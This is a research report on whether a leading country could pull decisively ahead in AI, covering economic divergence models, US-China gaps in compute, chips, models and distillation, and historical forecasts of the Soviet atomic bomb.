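They give about a 50% chance that software improvements alone could keep AI progress accelerating. If not, continued acceleration would need more physical work, would spread power more widely and might favour a different country.

### Sytsma's model of two economies

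Sytsma models a leader and a follower, each of which could be a country or a bloc, and tracks three gaps between them. The technology gap (*x*) compares the quality of their AI, the deployment gap (*z*) compares how widely they use it, and the hardware gap (*h*) compares how much computing infrastructure they have. After any temporary head start has ended, the gaps change each year as follows:

- change in *x* = λx × *x* + β × *z*
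- change in *z* = λz × *z* + ρ × *x*
- change in *h* = λh × *h* + μ × *y*

Here *y* is the gap in income. The three λs describe how each gap changes by itself. If λx is −0.14, copying halves the technology gap in about five years. The other coefficients link the gaps. Wider use produces experience that improves the technology (β), better technology encourages wider use (ρ), and higher income pays for more hardware (μ). When the leader lacks the hardware for all the AI it wants to use, a further term slows deployment, and only the use that the hardware allows improves the technology.

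If hardware is plentiful, the gaps shrink to zero only if λx + λz is below zero and λx × λz is greater than β × ρ. The forces that close the gaps must be stronger than the loop in which use improves technology and technology increases use. Suppose λx and λz are both −0.2, so each gap alone would shrink by nearly a fifth each year. If β and ρ are both 0.1, the gaps still shrink, because λx × λz is 0.04 and β × ρ is 0.01. If β and ρ are both 0.3, β × ρ rises to 0.09, and both gaps eventually grow by about 10% a year.

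These gaps are logarithms of ratios, so doubling a gap squares the ratio. If the leader's technology is twice as good as the follower's, doubling the gap once makes it four times as good, doubling it again makes it 16 times as good, and a third doubling makes it 256 times as good.

A widening gap of this kind is what Sytsma means by a decisive economic advantage, and the model has three routes to it:

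- **Self-reinforcing technology.** Better AI speeds up AI research so much that the technology gap feeds itself. In this case λx is above zero.
- **The development flywheel.** Copying would close the technology gap, but β × ρ is greater than λx × λz.
- **The hardware moat.** The leader doesn't have enough hardware, but it spends its extra income on more, which allows wider use and improves its technology. With fast investment, the gap widens if β × μ is greater than λx × (λh + μ).

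A shortage of hardware can hold a leader back or protect it. In one of Sytsma's example cases, the numbers imply that the gaps between leader and follower would widen if chips were plentiful but shrink if they were scarce. If the leader reinvested more of its income, the same shortage could keep the follower behind permanently.

### What the simulations found

Since nobody knows the right values, Sytsma ran the model with 4,000 sets of values drawn at random from wide ranges. The leader's head start lasted between 3 and 24 months, and general investment responded to differences in productivity either quickly or slowly. The table shows the percentage of runs with each result after 20 years, for the shortest and longest head starts.

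| Head start and investment | Gaps tend to close | Gaps widen, but income gap is below 100-fold | Income gap reaches 100-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months, slow | 23.6 | 37.6 | 38.8 |
| 3 months, fast | 20.4 | 33.8 | 45.8 |
| 24 months, slow | 20.2 | 21.4 | 58.4 |
| 24 months, fast | 21.6 | 16.4 | 62.0 |

Roughly 40% to 60% of runs, depending on these two conditions, reached a hundredfold income gap that was still widening. To open a hundredfold gap in 20 years, the leader must grow about 26 percentage points a year faster than the follower. In the middle group the leader was only about 30% richer on average, so a widening gap in the model may not be large within two decades.

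A longer head start made extreme gaps more common but hardly changed how often the gaps closed, because in the equations the size of a gap does not affect whether it grows or shrinks. If the system diverges, even a tiny lead eventually becomes huge.

About 96% of the runs that reached a hundredfold gap had self-reinforcing technology. In the other 82 runs, accumulation alone was enough. Of these, 80 involved the hardware moat and two involved the development flywheel, which is rare because a leader that keeps expanding its use of AI soon runs short of hardware. According to Sytsma's summary of the study, the median time to a hundredfold gap was about 10 years with self-reinforcing technology and about 14.5 years without it. Some runs with self-reinforcing technology took only three years.

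Sytsma also tested two policy packages that the follower could adopt once the leader was five times as rich. "Full-stack denial" restricts the leader's chips and supply chains and slows its research. "Ecosystem containment" limits the use of the leader's AI in other countries. The table shows how often each package prevented a hundredfold gap.

| Policy | Technology reinforces itself | Accumulation alone |
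|---|---|---|
| Weak denial | 3% | 30% |
| Strong denial | 12% | 93% |
| Weak containment | Under 1% | 10% |
| Strong containment | Under 1% | 19% |

Acting earlier helped most where technology reinforced itself. In those cases, strong denial prevented about a quarter of the hundredfold gaps if the follower used it early, but that share fell quickly with delay. Sytsma concludes that the timing of a response matters more than its strength. This fits the self-reinforcing cases better than the others, because where technology only accumulated, a strong response worked well even if it came late.

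Denial also fails against self-reinforcing technology partly because the model assumes it has a small effect. Strong denial lowers λx by 0.06, while the simulations allow λx to be as high as 0.50. A reduction that small can stop the technology gap from feeding itself only in cases already near the threshold for self-reinforcement. The simulations don't show whether a real government could do more.

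### Why the share of runs is not a probability

The share of runs in which one economy becomes a hundred times as rich as its rival depends on the ranges Sytsma chose, even though those ranges are wide. The 50% figure is therefore not the probability of that outcome. Each run draws λx from between −0.30 and 0.50, with every value equally likely. Five eighths of that range is above zero, and in this model a value above zero always makes the gaps widen. The choice of range alone therefore ensured that more than 60% of the runs would diverge.

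The upper limit of 0.50 depends on a guess about diffusion. Sytsma starts from an estimate that automated research would quadruple the speed of AI software progress. He assumes that half of this progress matters for the quality of technology and that the leader keeps a quarter of its speed-up after others copy it. If the leader kept only a twentieth, the upper limit would be about 0.1, and λx would be above zero in only about a quarter of the runs.

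The ranges for the other links also affect the results. β and ρ can each be anything from 0 to 1, so their product averages 0.25, while λx × λz cannot exceed 0.108 when λx is negative. Without hardware shortages, then, most runs would diverge even if copying always outweighed self-improvement. Sytsma says that β and ρ have no empirical precedent, and presents the results as what could happen under different conditions, not as a forecast.

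The model also treats catch-up as equally strong at every distance, although a follower that is far behind has more to copy. Sytsma notes that if catch-up grew stronger as the gap widened, some gaps would settle at a very large but finite size instead of growing forever. The model includes no trade in goods between the two economies and no third country that might help the follower. Still, the simulations show that a lead can widen without an intelligence explosion, though how likely that is will remain unknown until someone measures the links.

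### When everyone has the same technology

A gap can widen even if the follower gets the technology at once. Alonso, Berg and colleagues (2022), in *Will the AI revolution cause a great divergence?*, model a rich and a poor country and use "robots" to mean any technology that replaces workers. Firms in the rich country use more robots from the start because wages are higher there, so the rich country gains more when robots improve. Investors also move capital from the poor country to the rich one, where robots are more profitable, and the poor country's output falls for a time.

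*How Artificial Intelligence Could Widen the Gap Between Rich and Poor Nations* (Alonso, Kothari and Rehman, 2020) describes a further loss to poor countries if robots replace only unskilled workers. Poor countries tend to export goods made with unskilled labour, and robots would make those goods cheaper, which could permanently lower their incomes. All of this depends on robots being good substitutes for workers. If robots mostly made workers more productive, the gap need not widen in this way. The model concerns rich and poor countries in general, so it has little bearing on whether one rich country would leave the others behind.

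*The Staggering Welfare Consequences of Catch-Up Growth After AI* (2026), published by the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, assumes instead that poor countries automate the same tasks as rich ones after a fixed delay. The delay depends on how expensive machines are compared with workers. If the cost of machines halves every three years, a country where machines are ten times less competitive with workers than in rich countries waits about ten years, because closing a tenfold gap takes a little over three halvings.

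In the main scenario, rich economies become fully automated over 15 years and then grow by 18% a year. If developing countries automate ten years later, their average income after 25 years is about a fifth of what it would have been with no delay. Ten years of growth at 18% multiplies income about fivefold, so the delay accounts for nearly all of the loss. The extra gap would last if rich countries kept growing at 18%. If their growth later slowed to its old rate, developing countries would finish their own growth spurt and the extra gap would close.

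### What the models assume about diffusion

| Model | Assumption about diffusion | Result | Useful data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought's basic equation | None | The largest economy ends up with nearly everything | How much of a leader's progress others can copy, and how soon |
| Sytsma | Copying removes a fixed share of the gap each year, but self-improvement may outweigh it | The gap closes or grows without limit | Technology gaps at many dates, and whether wider use improves AI |
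| Alonso and colleagues | Both countries benefit from better robots, but high wages lead to more use | The richer country gains more | How easily robots replace workers at different wages |
| Coefficient Giving | Automation arrives after a fixed delay | The gap widens while growth speeds up | How long firms in poor countries take to automate |

Whether one advanced country can pull away from the others depends mostly on whether copying speeds up along with research. Suppose the leader's research adds six months of progress, measured at today's pace, to its lead each year, while copying closes half the gap each year. The gap settles at twelve months of progress, because copying then removes six months of it a year. If research becomes ten times faster but copying does not, the gap settles at ten years of today's progress. If copying also becomes ten times faster, the gap stays at twelve months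 of today's progress. Kokotajlo expects something like the first outcome when only the leader has very advanced AI, and Davidson expects something closer to the second when followers have good AI of their own.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a study of how countries could verify limits on AI, includes a model of a leader and a follower. The follower advances through its own research and by learning from the leader (diffusion), which stops if the follower overtakes. The study measures a lead by how many months the leader could halt its research and still be ahead. In this model, the length of the lead depends on diffusion, and the leader's speed determines whether it stays ahead.

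Measurements of AI models could help settle the question if they cover a period in which progress speeds up. In the example above, if only research becomes ten times faster, the follower still reaches each level of capability a year after the leader, but each year now contains ten times as much progress. If copying speeds up equally, the lag falls to just over a month. A lag that stays the same while progress accelerates would therefore mean that the follower is falling further behind in capability.

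## Where AI capability lies now

AI companies depend on a long supply chain, and different places dominate different parts of it. The United States has most of the computing power and the best models. But it imports most of its advanced chips, and Chinese companies have usually matched its models within months while using far less computing power.

### Computing power

Training and running AI models takes huge numbers of specialised chips, whose computing power researchers call "compute". Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* (October 2026) estimates that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. The estimate combines customs records with data on domestic production, so it includes the chips that China makes itself. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) got similar shares, about 75% and 15%, from a dataset of large computer clusters.

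These shares could change quickly. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that rate, the most recent year's sales make up about 60% of all the AI computing power ever sold, so a country that suddenly bought far more chips could have a much larger share within two years.

Ownership is also concentrated. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held an estimated 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. But they don't use all of it themselves. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, most leading AI developers do not own the chips they use. A Chinese company can rent American-owned chips in a data centre in a third country.

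China still produces little AI compute of its own. Epoch AI expects Huawei, the country's leading chip designer, to produce less than 4% as much as the American company Nvidia in 2026. Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, which SpaceX runs in Tennessee.

### Chips that no country can make alone

Nvidia designs its chips in California, but the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them. Haver Analytics describes Taiwan as the main source of imported AI chips for both the United States and China. TSMC needs machines from the Dutch company ASML. Japanese companies supply much of the light-sensitive chemicals and silicon wafers, as well as equipment for treating the wafers. South Korean companies make most of the very fast memory that AI chips need. Closelooknet (2026) describes this as a chain in which trouble at any link affects all the others.

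Trade figures show the same dependence. The Asset's *AI rewires trade, Asia tops in related exports, US in imports* reports that Asia accounts for 65% of the world's AI-related exports and that American imports of such goods have tripled since 2023.

80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* says the United States makes about 50 times as much AI computing power as China. That can be true only if chips designed by an American company and made by a Taiwanese one count as American. If they counted as Taiwanese, the United States would look like a large buyer of chips with a small chip industry of its own.

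However, Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to disruptions in the supply of semiconductors. China can't buy ASML's most advanced chipmaking machines, and it makes too little fast memory. Only about 16% of Huawei's AI chips this year use Chinese-made memory, and the rest depend on stockpiles, smuggling or slower substitutes.

### Researchers and money

More than half of the world's top AI researchers are of Chinese origin, judging by papers at NeurIPS, the main AI conference (*China increasingly depends on copying American AI*, Hindustan Times). Many work in the United States and tend to stay there. Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, reports that of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who were at American institutions in 2019, 87 still were in 2025.

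The United States has kept most of the foreign AI researchers it had but now attracts far fewer new ones. The Next Web (2026), citing Stanford University's *AI Index*, an annual collection of statistics about AI, reports that the migration of AI researchers to the United States has fallen by 89% since 2017. This decline may have little effect over the next two or three years but a large effect over the next twenty.

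Which country seems ahead overall depends on the measure. In the table, the numbers of models, papers and patents are from the AI Index, as reported in Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows*. The spending projection is from Goldman Sachs, as quoted by Heffernan (2026) in *United States vs China*.

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| AI compute since 2022 | 72% | about 10% |
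| Private investment in AI, 2025 | $285.9 billion | $12.4 billion |
| Projected capital spending by the largest technology companies, 2026 | $764 billion | $102 billion |
| Major AI models, 2025 | 50 | 30 |
| Share of AI research papers, 2024 | 7.6% | 17.8% |
| Share of AI patents granted, 2024 | 12.1% | 74.2% |

Capital spending is probably a better measure of the AI gap between the United States and China than private investment, because much Chinese funding comes from the state. US capital spending is about 7.5 times China's, close to the gap in compute, while US private investment is 23 times China's. China leads in papers and patents but does not have the best models.

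Revenue is even more concentrated than compute. China's six leading AI firms together earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do. One reason is that most of them publish their best models as open weights, so anyone can download and run them without paying the developer.

### How far behind Chinese models are

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines the results of many tests into a single score. Every model at the frontier of this index between 2023 and the start of 2026 came from the United States. Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed the frontier by an average of seven months, with lags ranging from four to 14 months.

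Part of that variation comes from the timing of releases. Kimi K2.6, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot, scored 151.6 when it came out in April 2026, according to Epoch AI. OpenAI's GPT-5 had scored 150 in August 2025, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 that November. Counting from Gemini's release, Kimi was five months behind. If the frontier rose steadily between the two American releases, it passed 151.6 in late September, and Kimi was about seven months behind.

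The lag can mean either how long ago the leader was where the follower is now, or how long the follower will take to reach where the leader is now, as scaling01 points out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*. Nearly all published figures measure the first, backward-looking lag. The two would differ if the follower were about to lose access to chips.

Estimates of how far China trailed the US changed a lot during 2026. In April the US government's testing centre judged that the newest model from DeepSeek, another Chinese company, was about eight months behind. In July Moonshot released Kimi K3, which immediately ranked first in a popular ranking of coding ability. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) suggested that the American lead might have collapsed, and La Nouvelle Tribune's *États-Unis ou Chine* (2026) put the gap at a few weeks.

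More careful testing found a longer lag. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* reports that a joint American and British government assessment found Kimi K3 about six months behind in cyber capabilities. Britain's AI Security Institute estimated that the best Chinese open-weight models were four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten for most of 2025, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. By late November, Ahmed (2026) warned of a lag of up to nine months in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*.

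Most of these estimates fall between four and nine months. That range overlaps heavily with the range for 2023 to 2025, so there is only weak evidence that the lag is shrinking or growing.

The true lag may be longer than the gap between release dates. An article in the newsletter ChinaTalk argues that OpenAI and Anthropic often withhold their best models for months, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly, so it adds two months to the lag. Some Chinese models may also do better on well-known tests than in ordinary use.

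### Why the AI Index called the gap closed

The 2026 AI Index concluded that the performance gap between American and Chinese models had "effectively closed". It relied on Arena, a website where people see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. In March 2026 the best American model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was rated 1,503, which was 39 points, or 2.7%, above the best Chinese model, Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, at 1,464.

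Arena's ratings work like chess ratings, in which only the difference between two players matters. If *d* is that difference, the stronger model should win a share of the votes equal to 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)). For a difference of 39 points, that share is about 56%. The 2.7% figure is arbitrary, because adding 1,000 points to every model's rating would reduce it to 1.6% without changing any votes.

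A model that wins only 56% of the votes can still be months ahead. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), voters also preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5 mini, its smaller and cheaper version, about 56% of the time. On the Capabilities Index, an earlier OpenAI model had passed GPT-5 mini's level about four months before. People often ask Arena's models questions that both can answer well, so their votes depend partly on style. The Capabilities Index includes much harder problems, which separate the models better.

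Gaps in ordinary test scores are also hard to interpret. The Next Web's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* reports a Bloomberg analysis in which the gap fell to 6% from between 10% and 15%. Converting 6% into a lead in months requires knowing how fast the leader's score was rising, and scores rise slowly once models can solve nearly all of a test.

The AI Index was right that an ordinary user would notice little difference between the best American and Chinese models. The lag in months is more useful for judging whether one country could pull away, because it can be compared with the speed of progress.

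### Why the lag is short despite the gap in compute

The leading American AI companies have access to about 16 times as much compute as the leading Chinese ones, even counting what the Chinese companies rent abroad. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, used the past relationship between compute and capability to estimate that this advantage alone should put American models about 13 months ahead. It attributes most of the difference between 13 months and the actual lag to distillation (training on a stronger model's outputs), which it estimates shortens the lag by about 6.5 months.

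A 16-fold advantage is four doublings, so the estimate implies that each doubling of compute is worth a little over three months. Regaining half of the 13 months would therefore help the Chinese companies as much as two doublings, or four times as many chips.

The estimate's two main assumptions are that compute improves Chinese and American models equally, and that results from a few distillation experiments, such as those DeepSeek published with its R1 model, apply to the best models of 2026. *Keeping up with the GPTs* uses partly different evidence and comes to a similar conclusion, that distillation probably makes compute several times more effective, but less than ten times. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* equates a tenfold compute advantage with a lead of one to two years, whereas the Institute for Progress's figures imply about 11 months.

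The Institute for Progress's numbers fit the measured lag almost too closely, since attributing the whole difference to distillation leaves little room for anything else Chinese companies learn from American ones. If other kinds of learning also helped, either distillation shortens the lag by less than 6.5 months or the lag without any of them would be longer than 13 months.

### How distillation works, and how much it explains

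To distil a model, a developer sends it a great many questions, records the answers and, where possible, the reasoning, and trains its own model to imitate both. Leading companies now teach models to reason through reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a problem many times and learns from the attempts that succeed. American companies spend more than half of their compute on this and related techniques, up from about a twentieth in early 2024. Distillation is much cheaper because it lets a follower copy the results without repeating all the attempts.

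In one experiment, DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples from its best model, and the small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8%. But a model that is too small fails to pick up much of the larger model's ability. DeepSeek's R1 scored 79.8% on a competition mathematics test. A model trained on R1's output, with 32 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), scored 72.6%, and one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9%.

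Distillation is a standard technique, and developers often use it on their own models or with permission. The dispute is over Chinese companies that disguise who they are to get around American companies' restrictions. Anthropic found that five Chinese firms had collected more than 180 million messages from its models in five months. Three American agencies concluded in the NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) that distillation was the core of these companies' strategy. China's commerce ministry denied this and said that American companies had distilled Chinese models, according to ITPro's *What is AI distillation?*

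The number of messages measures how much the companies copied, but not how much copying helped them. Beren (2026), in *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be*, argues that outputs from American models give a model a very good start in learning to reason but are far from the main reason for Chinese progress. Chinese companies also have their own ideas. Chan testified to Congress about designs from DeepSeek and Moonshot that reduce the compute and memory a model needs. Because the companies publish such designs, American developers can use them too.

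### The advantages of following

ChinaTalk compares Chinese companies to a cyclist who is drafting, or riding close behind another to meet less wind. Distillation is only one way to benefit from the leading companies' work. Specialist firms sell training data and practice problems to the leading companies at high prices, then sell them more widely and far more cheaply some months later. Knowledge also spreads when researchers change jobs, talk to friends and publish papers, and when spies steal secrets.

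Just learning that something is possible can help others catch up, as it did with OpenAI's reasoning model o1. Several other companies had their own reasoning models within months, some trained with several times less compute. Academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, seven months after its release. But even a company that knew exactly what to do would have to train a new model, and its rivals would keep improving in the meantime.

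Much of this also helps the leaders, since they can read the same papers and hire the same people. A Chinese company that only copied would always be behind, but catching up cheaply might put it in a good position to overtake the leaders with an invention of its own.

When a follower relies on distilling the leader's models, its lag depends on what the leader does. Suppose American companies tested each new model for six months longer before releasing it. Chinese companies would have to wait six months longer to distil it, so they might lose about as much time as the Americans. A leader that slowed down might therefore keep most of its lead, at least until the follower no longer needed the leader's models.

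### Bought, rented and smuggled chips

Chinese companies also use far more foreign chips than they can import legally. Epoch AI estimates that by the end of 2025, smugglers had brought chips into China with the computing power of between 290,000 and 1.6 million Nvidia H100s. Its middle estimate of 660,000 is about 3% of the world's AI compute, but roughly a third of China's.

Renting has become an even more important route. Tencent has a deal to rent advanced chips from Oracle, and ByteDance, which owns TikTok, uses a cluster of Nvidia's best chips in Norway. Most of the rented capacity is in Malaysia and Singapore. In 2025, four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives, because sending their training data over the internet could have taken months. They planned to train a model on about 300 rented servers and fly home with it.

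The servers in Malaysia count towards Malaysia's share of compute, even though the model they produce counts as Chinese. China's 10% share therefore understates the compute its companies can use, which is why the comparison between companies includes the compute they rent.

### Attempts to slow the spread

The American and Dutch governments have kept ASML's most advanced machines out of China since 2019. The United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips in 2022 and of fast memory in December 2024. But in January 2026 it approved sales of Nvidia's powerful H200 chip, though the Chinese government told its companies to hold off on buying it. Chinese firms also bought more than a million Nvidia graphics cards that fall just under the legal limits this year.

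Better enforcement can close a particular route. After the United States threatened to restrict Malaysia's supply of AI chips, the Malaysian government made exporters of such chips get a permit. China's server imports from Singapore and Malaysia dropped by roughly four fifths afterwards. This is good evidence that the permits disrupted the trade, but some buyers may have found other routes or rented chips instead.

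Until recently, American rules did not stop Chinese companies from renting chips abroad. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that supply a lot of computing power to Chinese companies. No model released so far can show the rule's effect, because developers would have trained it before November.

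The chip controls have very probably left Chinese companies with less compute. It is less clear how much they have lengthened China's lag, since nobody can observe what the lag would have been without them. CEPA's *America's AI Advantage Depends on Competition and Compute* argues that China will reach advanced AI anyway, probably within a handful of years. Even if that is right, a delay of a few years would matter a great deal if AI progress sped up sharply in the meantime.

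American companies have also tried to stop distillation. OpenAI and Anthropic now hide their models' full reasoning and use software to detect suspicious requests. Anthropic says these measures have cut the data that distillers collect by 90–99%, and it expects them to reduce its revenue by perhaps 5–7%. At OpenAI, testers who tried to recover the hidden reasoning succeeded 54% of the time before the changes and less than 1% afterwards.

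These effects are large, but both companies are measuring their own defences, and Anthropic expects attackers to find ways around them. Grey-market sellers offer access to Claude through foreign intermediaries, and some also sell their customers' conversations as training data. Researchers have shown that a model can learn to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary. Hiding the reasoning also does little to protect coding skills, because customers need to see the code and can test whether it works.

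The Institute for Progress's figures imply that the lag would eventually grow to about 13 months if distillation stopped completely. If the lag instead stayed near seven months, Beren's view would look much more plausible.

### Where people use AI

Countries rank very differently by AI use than by AI capability. Microsoft estimated that 64% of working-age people in the United Arab Emirates and 61% in Singapore used generative AI in the second half of 2025, compared with 28% in the United States, which ranked 24th. Neither of the top two countries had built a frontier model. The estimates rely partly on data from Microsoft's own products, so they may be less reliable where few people use those products. They also don't measure how much each person uses AI, and one programmer running agents all day may use it more than a hundred occasional users combined.

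Chinese models are popular abroad because they are cheap and companies can adapt them. Among the most-used models on OpenRouter, a service that lets developers switch between models, the share of traffic going to Chinese open-weight models rose from under 2% in late 2024 to about 61% in 2026, La Nouvelle Tribune reports. OpenRouter is not typical, though, since most Claude users, for example, don't access it that way. Among consumers, ChatGPT has more than twice as many weekly users as ByteDance's chatbot has monthly users.

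China may be further ahead in putting AI into physical industry. It installs industrial robots at nine times the American rate, though many of them use little AI. Astral Codex Ten describes a Chinese strategy of "fast follow," in which China accepts having somewhat weaker models for about ten years but uses them more widely in manufacturing and weapons. If Jeffrey Ding's argument about general-purpose technologies is right, this strategy could work well economically. It would be much riskier if a lead of a few months could become overwhelming.

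### Which parts have a single locus

Of the activities usually called AI, frontier model development comes closest to being concentrated in one place. OpenAI and Anthropic are in San Francisco, and Google is less than an hour's drive away, although its AI division, Google DeepMind, has its headquarters in London. But the Bay Area is only months ahead of companies in Beijing and Hangzhou, so it would be easier to replace than its record suggests.

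ASML and TSMC get less public attention and are much harder to replace. Each dominates a step in chip production that China has spent years trying to master, and neither is based in the United States. The American government's influence over both depends on alliances and trade.

Compute is concentrated in the United States, which has a 72% share, but not in any one place within the country. Data centres can be built wherever there is land and power, and customers can use them from another continent. The US share is therefore a less secure source of control than ASML's monopoly, unless the government can also regulate who rents the chips. Research talent is even more divided, because China educates many of the people American companies employ. AI use has no single centre, and the countries with the most users per person are mostly small, rich ones that buy their AI from others.

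## Past forecasts of national leads and how they turned out

Since 1945, officials and scholars have often forecast which country would lead in technology and for how long, and some of these forecasts can now be checked. The best documented ones concern the atomic bomb. Their subject was clear because one country had the bomb, only one other seemed likely to build it soon, and the monopoly ended on a known date.

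### How long would the atomic monopoly last?

The American-led Manhattan Project tested the first atomic bomb in July 1945. President Roosevelt may have believed that the United States and Britain could remain the only countries with the bomb. Two historians cited in Burr's *The Atomic Bomb and the End of World War II* (2005) think his science advisers wrote a memorandum in September 1944 to correct this view. Secretary of War Stimson told President Truman in *Memorandum discussed with the President* (1945) that no other country could build a bomb for some years, but that the American monopoly would almost certainly end.

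People disagreed mainly about how many years other nations would need to catch up with the United States. In *The Franck Report*, Franck, Hughes and other Manhattan Project scientists (1945) thought other nations might need three or four years to overcome the American head start, and eight or ten to draw even. The historian Gordin collected many other estimates in *How Long Until Armageddon?*, and Steury (2005) traced those of American intelligence in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*. The table gives a selection.

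| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Expected date of a Soviet bomb |
|---|---|---|
| Franck and colleagues | June 1945 | 1948–49 |
| General Leslie Groves, head of the Manhattan Project | November 1945 | 1960–65 |
| Senator Arthur Vandenberg | December 1945 | about 1947 |
| The physicists Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz | 1946 | about 1951 |
| CIA | October 1946 | 1950–53 |
| The physicist Arthur Compton | May 1948 | 1952 at the earliest, perhaps after 1970 |
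| CIA | August 1949 | most probably mid-1953 |

The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949, so Franck and colleagues were about right and Groves was wrong by more than a decade. Vandenberg's guess was too short, and he changed it to five years within months.

In September 1945, Groves told the War Department that the Soviets would need up to ten years to build an atomic bomb. Two months later he told the Senate that they would need 15 to 20 years if they worked in complete secrecy, and that 20 was more likely. He thought poorly of Soviet engineers, and War on the Rocks reports that American industrialists had told him the Soviet Union lacked the necessary industry. Unlike most other forecasters, he also knew the secret that an Anglo-American trust controlled 97% of the world's known uranium.

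Franck and colleagues thought neither secrecy nor control of uranium would work for long. Soviet physicists had understood the basic science by 1940, and after the war the project's scientists would scatter to universities and keep working on related problems. The Soviet Union also covered a fifth of the world's land, so it would very probably find uranium of its own.

Gordin observes that people with more access to secret information generally expected the monopoly to last longer. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the bomb, wrote in 1948 that the Soviets would not have one for a long time. But the physicists who gave shorter estimates were only partly right about the reasons. The main obstacles were uranium and heavy industry, as Groves had expected, but he did not foresee how much Stalin would sacrifice to overcome them. Stalin stripped factories from Eastern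 Europe and diverted resources from a very poor population.

According to Marginal Revolution's *Estimating when the Soviets could produce a nuclear weapon* (2010), a note on Gordin's book about the US nuclear monopoly, the Air Force was the only institution to predict the date of the first Soviet bomb correctly. It also had a reason to expect an early bomb, which would make its bombers seem more necessary. The Navy, which feared becoming obsolete, expected a late one. From this one outcome, we can't tell whether the Air Force had better judgement or a bias that happened to favour the right answer.

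### Why the CIA expected 1953

CIA analysts first estimated that the Soviet Union would have an atomic bomb between 1950 and 1953. As they studied the question further, they moved towards the end of that range. They last gave mid-1953 as the most probable date on 24 August 1949, five days before the first Soviet test.

They had evidence that the programme was further along. In early 1947 a source at a chemical plant in Soviet-occupied Germany reported that the plant was sending the Soviet Union 30 tons of very pure calcium a month. The United States made three to five tons a year. Calcium that pure was used only in nuclear programmes, to extract uranium metal from ore. Each month's shipment was enough to produce up to 60 tons of uranium.

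The analysts compared this figure with their estimate of Soviet ore reserves, which relied on pre-war geological surveys. The estimated reserves were too small for the programme, so they concluded that the programme was in trouble. They should have doubted the surveys instead. Soviet miners were already working low-grade but usable deposits in the Urals.

The American project was quite a good timetable for the Soviet one, though Steury also blames the analysts for using it when the Soviets had spies, German scientists and the knowledge that a bomb would work. The Americans took about 31 months from their first working reactor to their first test. The Soviets took 32 months, starting from their first reactor in December 1946. In June 1947 the analysts used the American pace to calculate a date of January 1950, which was only four months too late, but they mistakenly treated it as the earliest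 possible date rather than a likely one.

### How much help did the Soviets have?

Soviet spies obtained perhaps 10,000 pages on the American and British work, including a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord 2022) reports that historians often credit espionage with saving the Soviets one to two years. The most valuable information may have been that a reactor could make plutonium for a bomb, which the Soviets learned from espionage in March 1943. They might otherwise have learned this only in August 1945, when the American government published the Smyth Report, an official account of how it had made the bomb.

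By then the Soviets knew most of what the Smyth Report contained. But the first edition included a sentence on reactor poisoning, in which by-products build up and can shut down a reactor. American censors removed the sentence from the second edition, and Soviet readers who compared the two editions realised it must be important. The bombing of Hiroshima showed the most valuable fact, that a bomb was feasible, and the Soviet government immediately expanded its programme.

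The Soviets also had able physicists. Lev Landau thought of a nuclear chain reaction in 1934, about a year after the first person to do so. The Soviets captured uranium in Germany, which the head of their programme said brought their first plutonium reactor forward by about a year.

If these savings can be added together, the Soviet Union would have tested a bomb in 1951 or 1952 without the spies and the German uranium. Bethe and Seitz's estimate and the CIA's first range would then have been about right for the Soviets working alone, but both left out the help. Groves's estimate to the Senate was far too long with or without the help.

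A government's willingness to spend on an atomic bomb seems to have mattered at least as much as what its scientists knew. British scientists had worked on the Manhattan Project, but Britain did not test a bomb until 1952, three years after the Soviet Union. France followed in 1960 and China in 1964.

### Why four years of monopoly did not bring domination

American leaders expected the bomb to give them power over the Soviet Union. In May 1945 Secretary of War Henry Stimson called it the "master card" in diplomacy. *Atomic Cowboys* (Battle 2026) recounts that in September Secretary of State James Byrnes told the Soviet foreign minister he would pull an atomic bomb out of his hip pocket if the Soviets kept stalling. But during the four years when only the United States had the bomb, the Soviet Union took control of most of Eastern Europe and blockaded West Berlin for nearly a year.

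One reason is that the United States had very few bombs. The Past's *The ultimate arms race* gives the stockpile as nine at the end of 1946, 13 in 1947 and 50 at the end of 1948. According to the Nuclear Secrecy Blog, the air force asked for at least 123 in September 1945, when there was material for one or two. Even senior officials did not know how few there were. According to American Diplomacy's *The Sandia Pioneers* (2002), someone present when Truman learned the true number in 1947 thought he looked "grim and gray".

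Delivering the bombs would also have been difficult. According to Battle, only 22 American bombers could carry them in 1947. The bombers lacked the range to return from some targets, so crews would have had to fly those missions one way. Much of the target information was out of date. On the ground, the Soviet Union and its allies had about 250 divisions in 1948, against fewer than 20 on the Western side.

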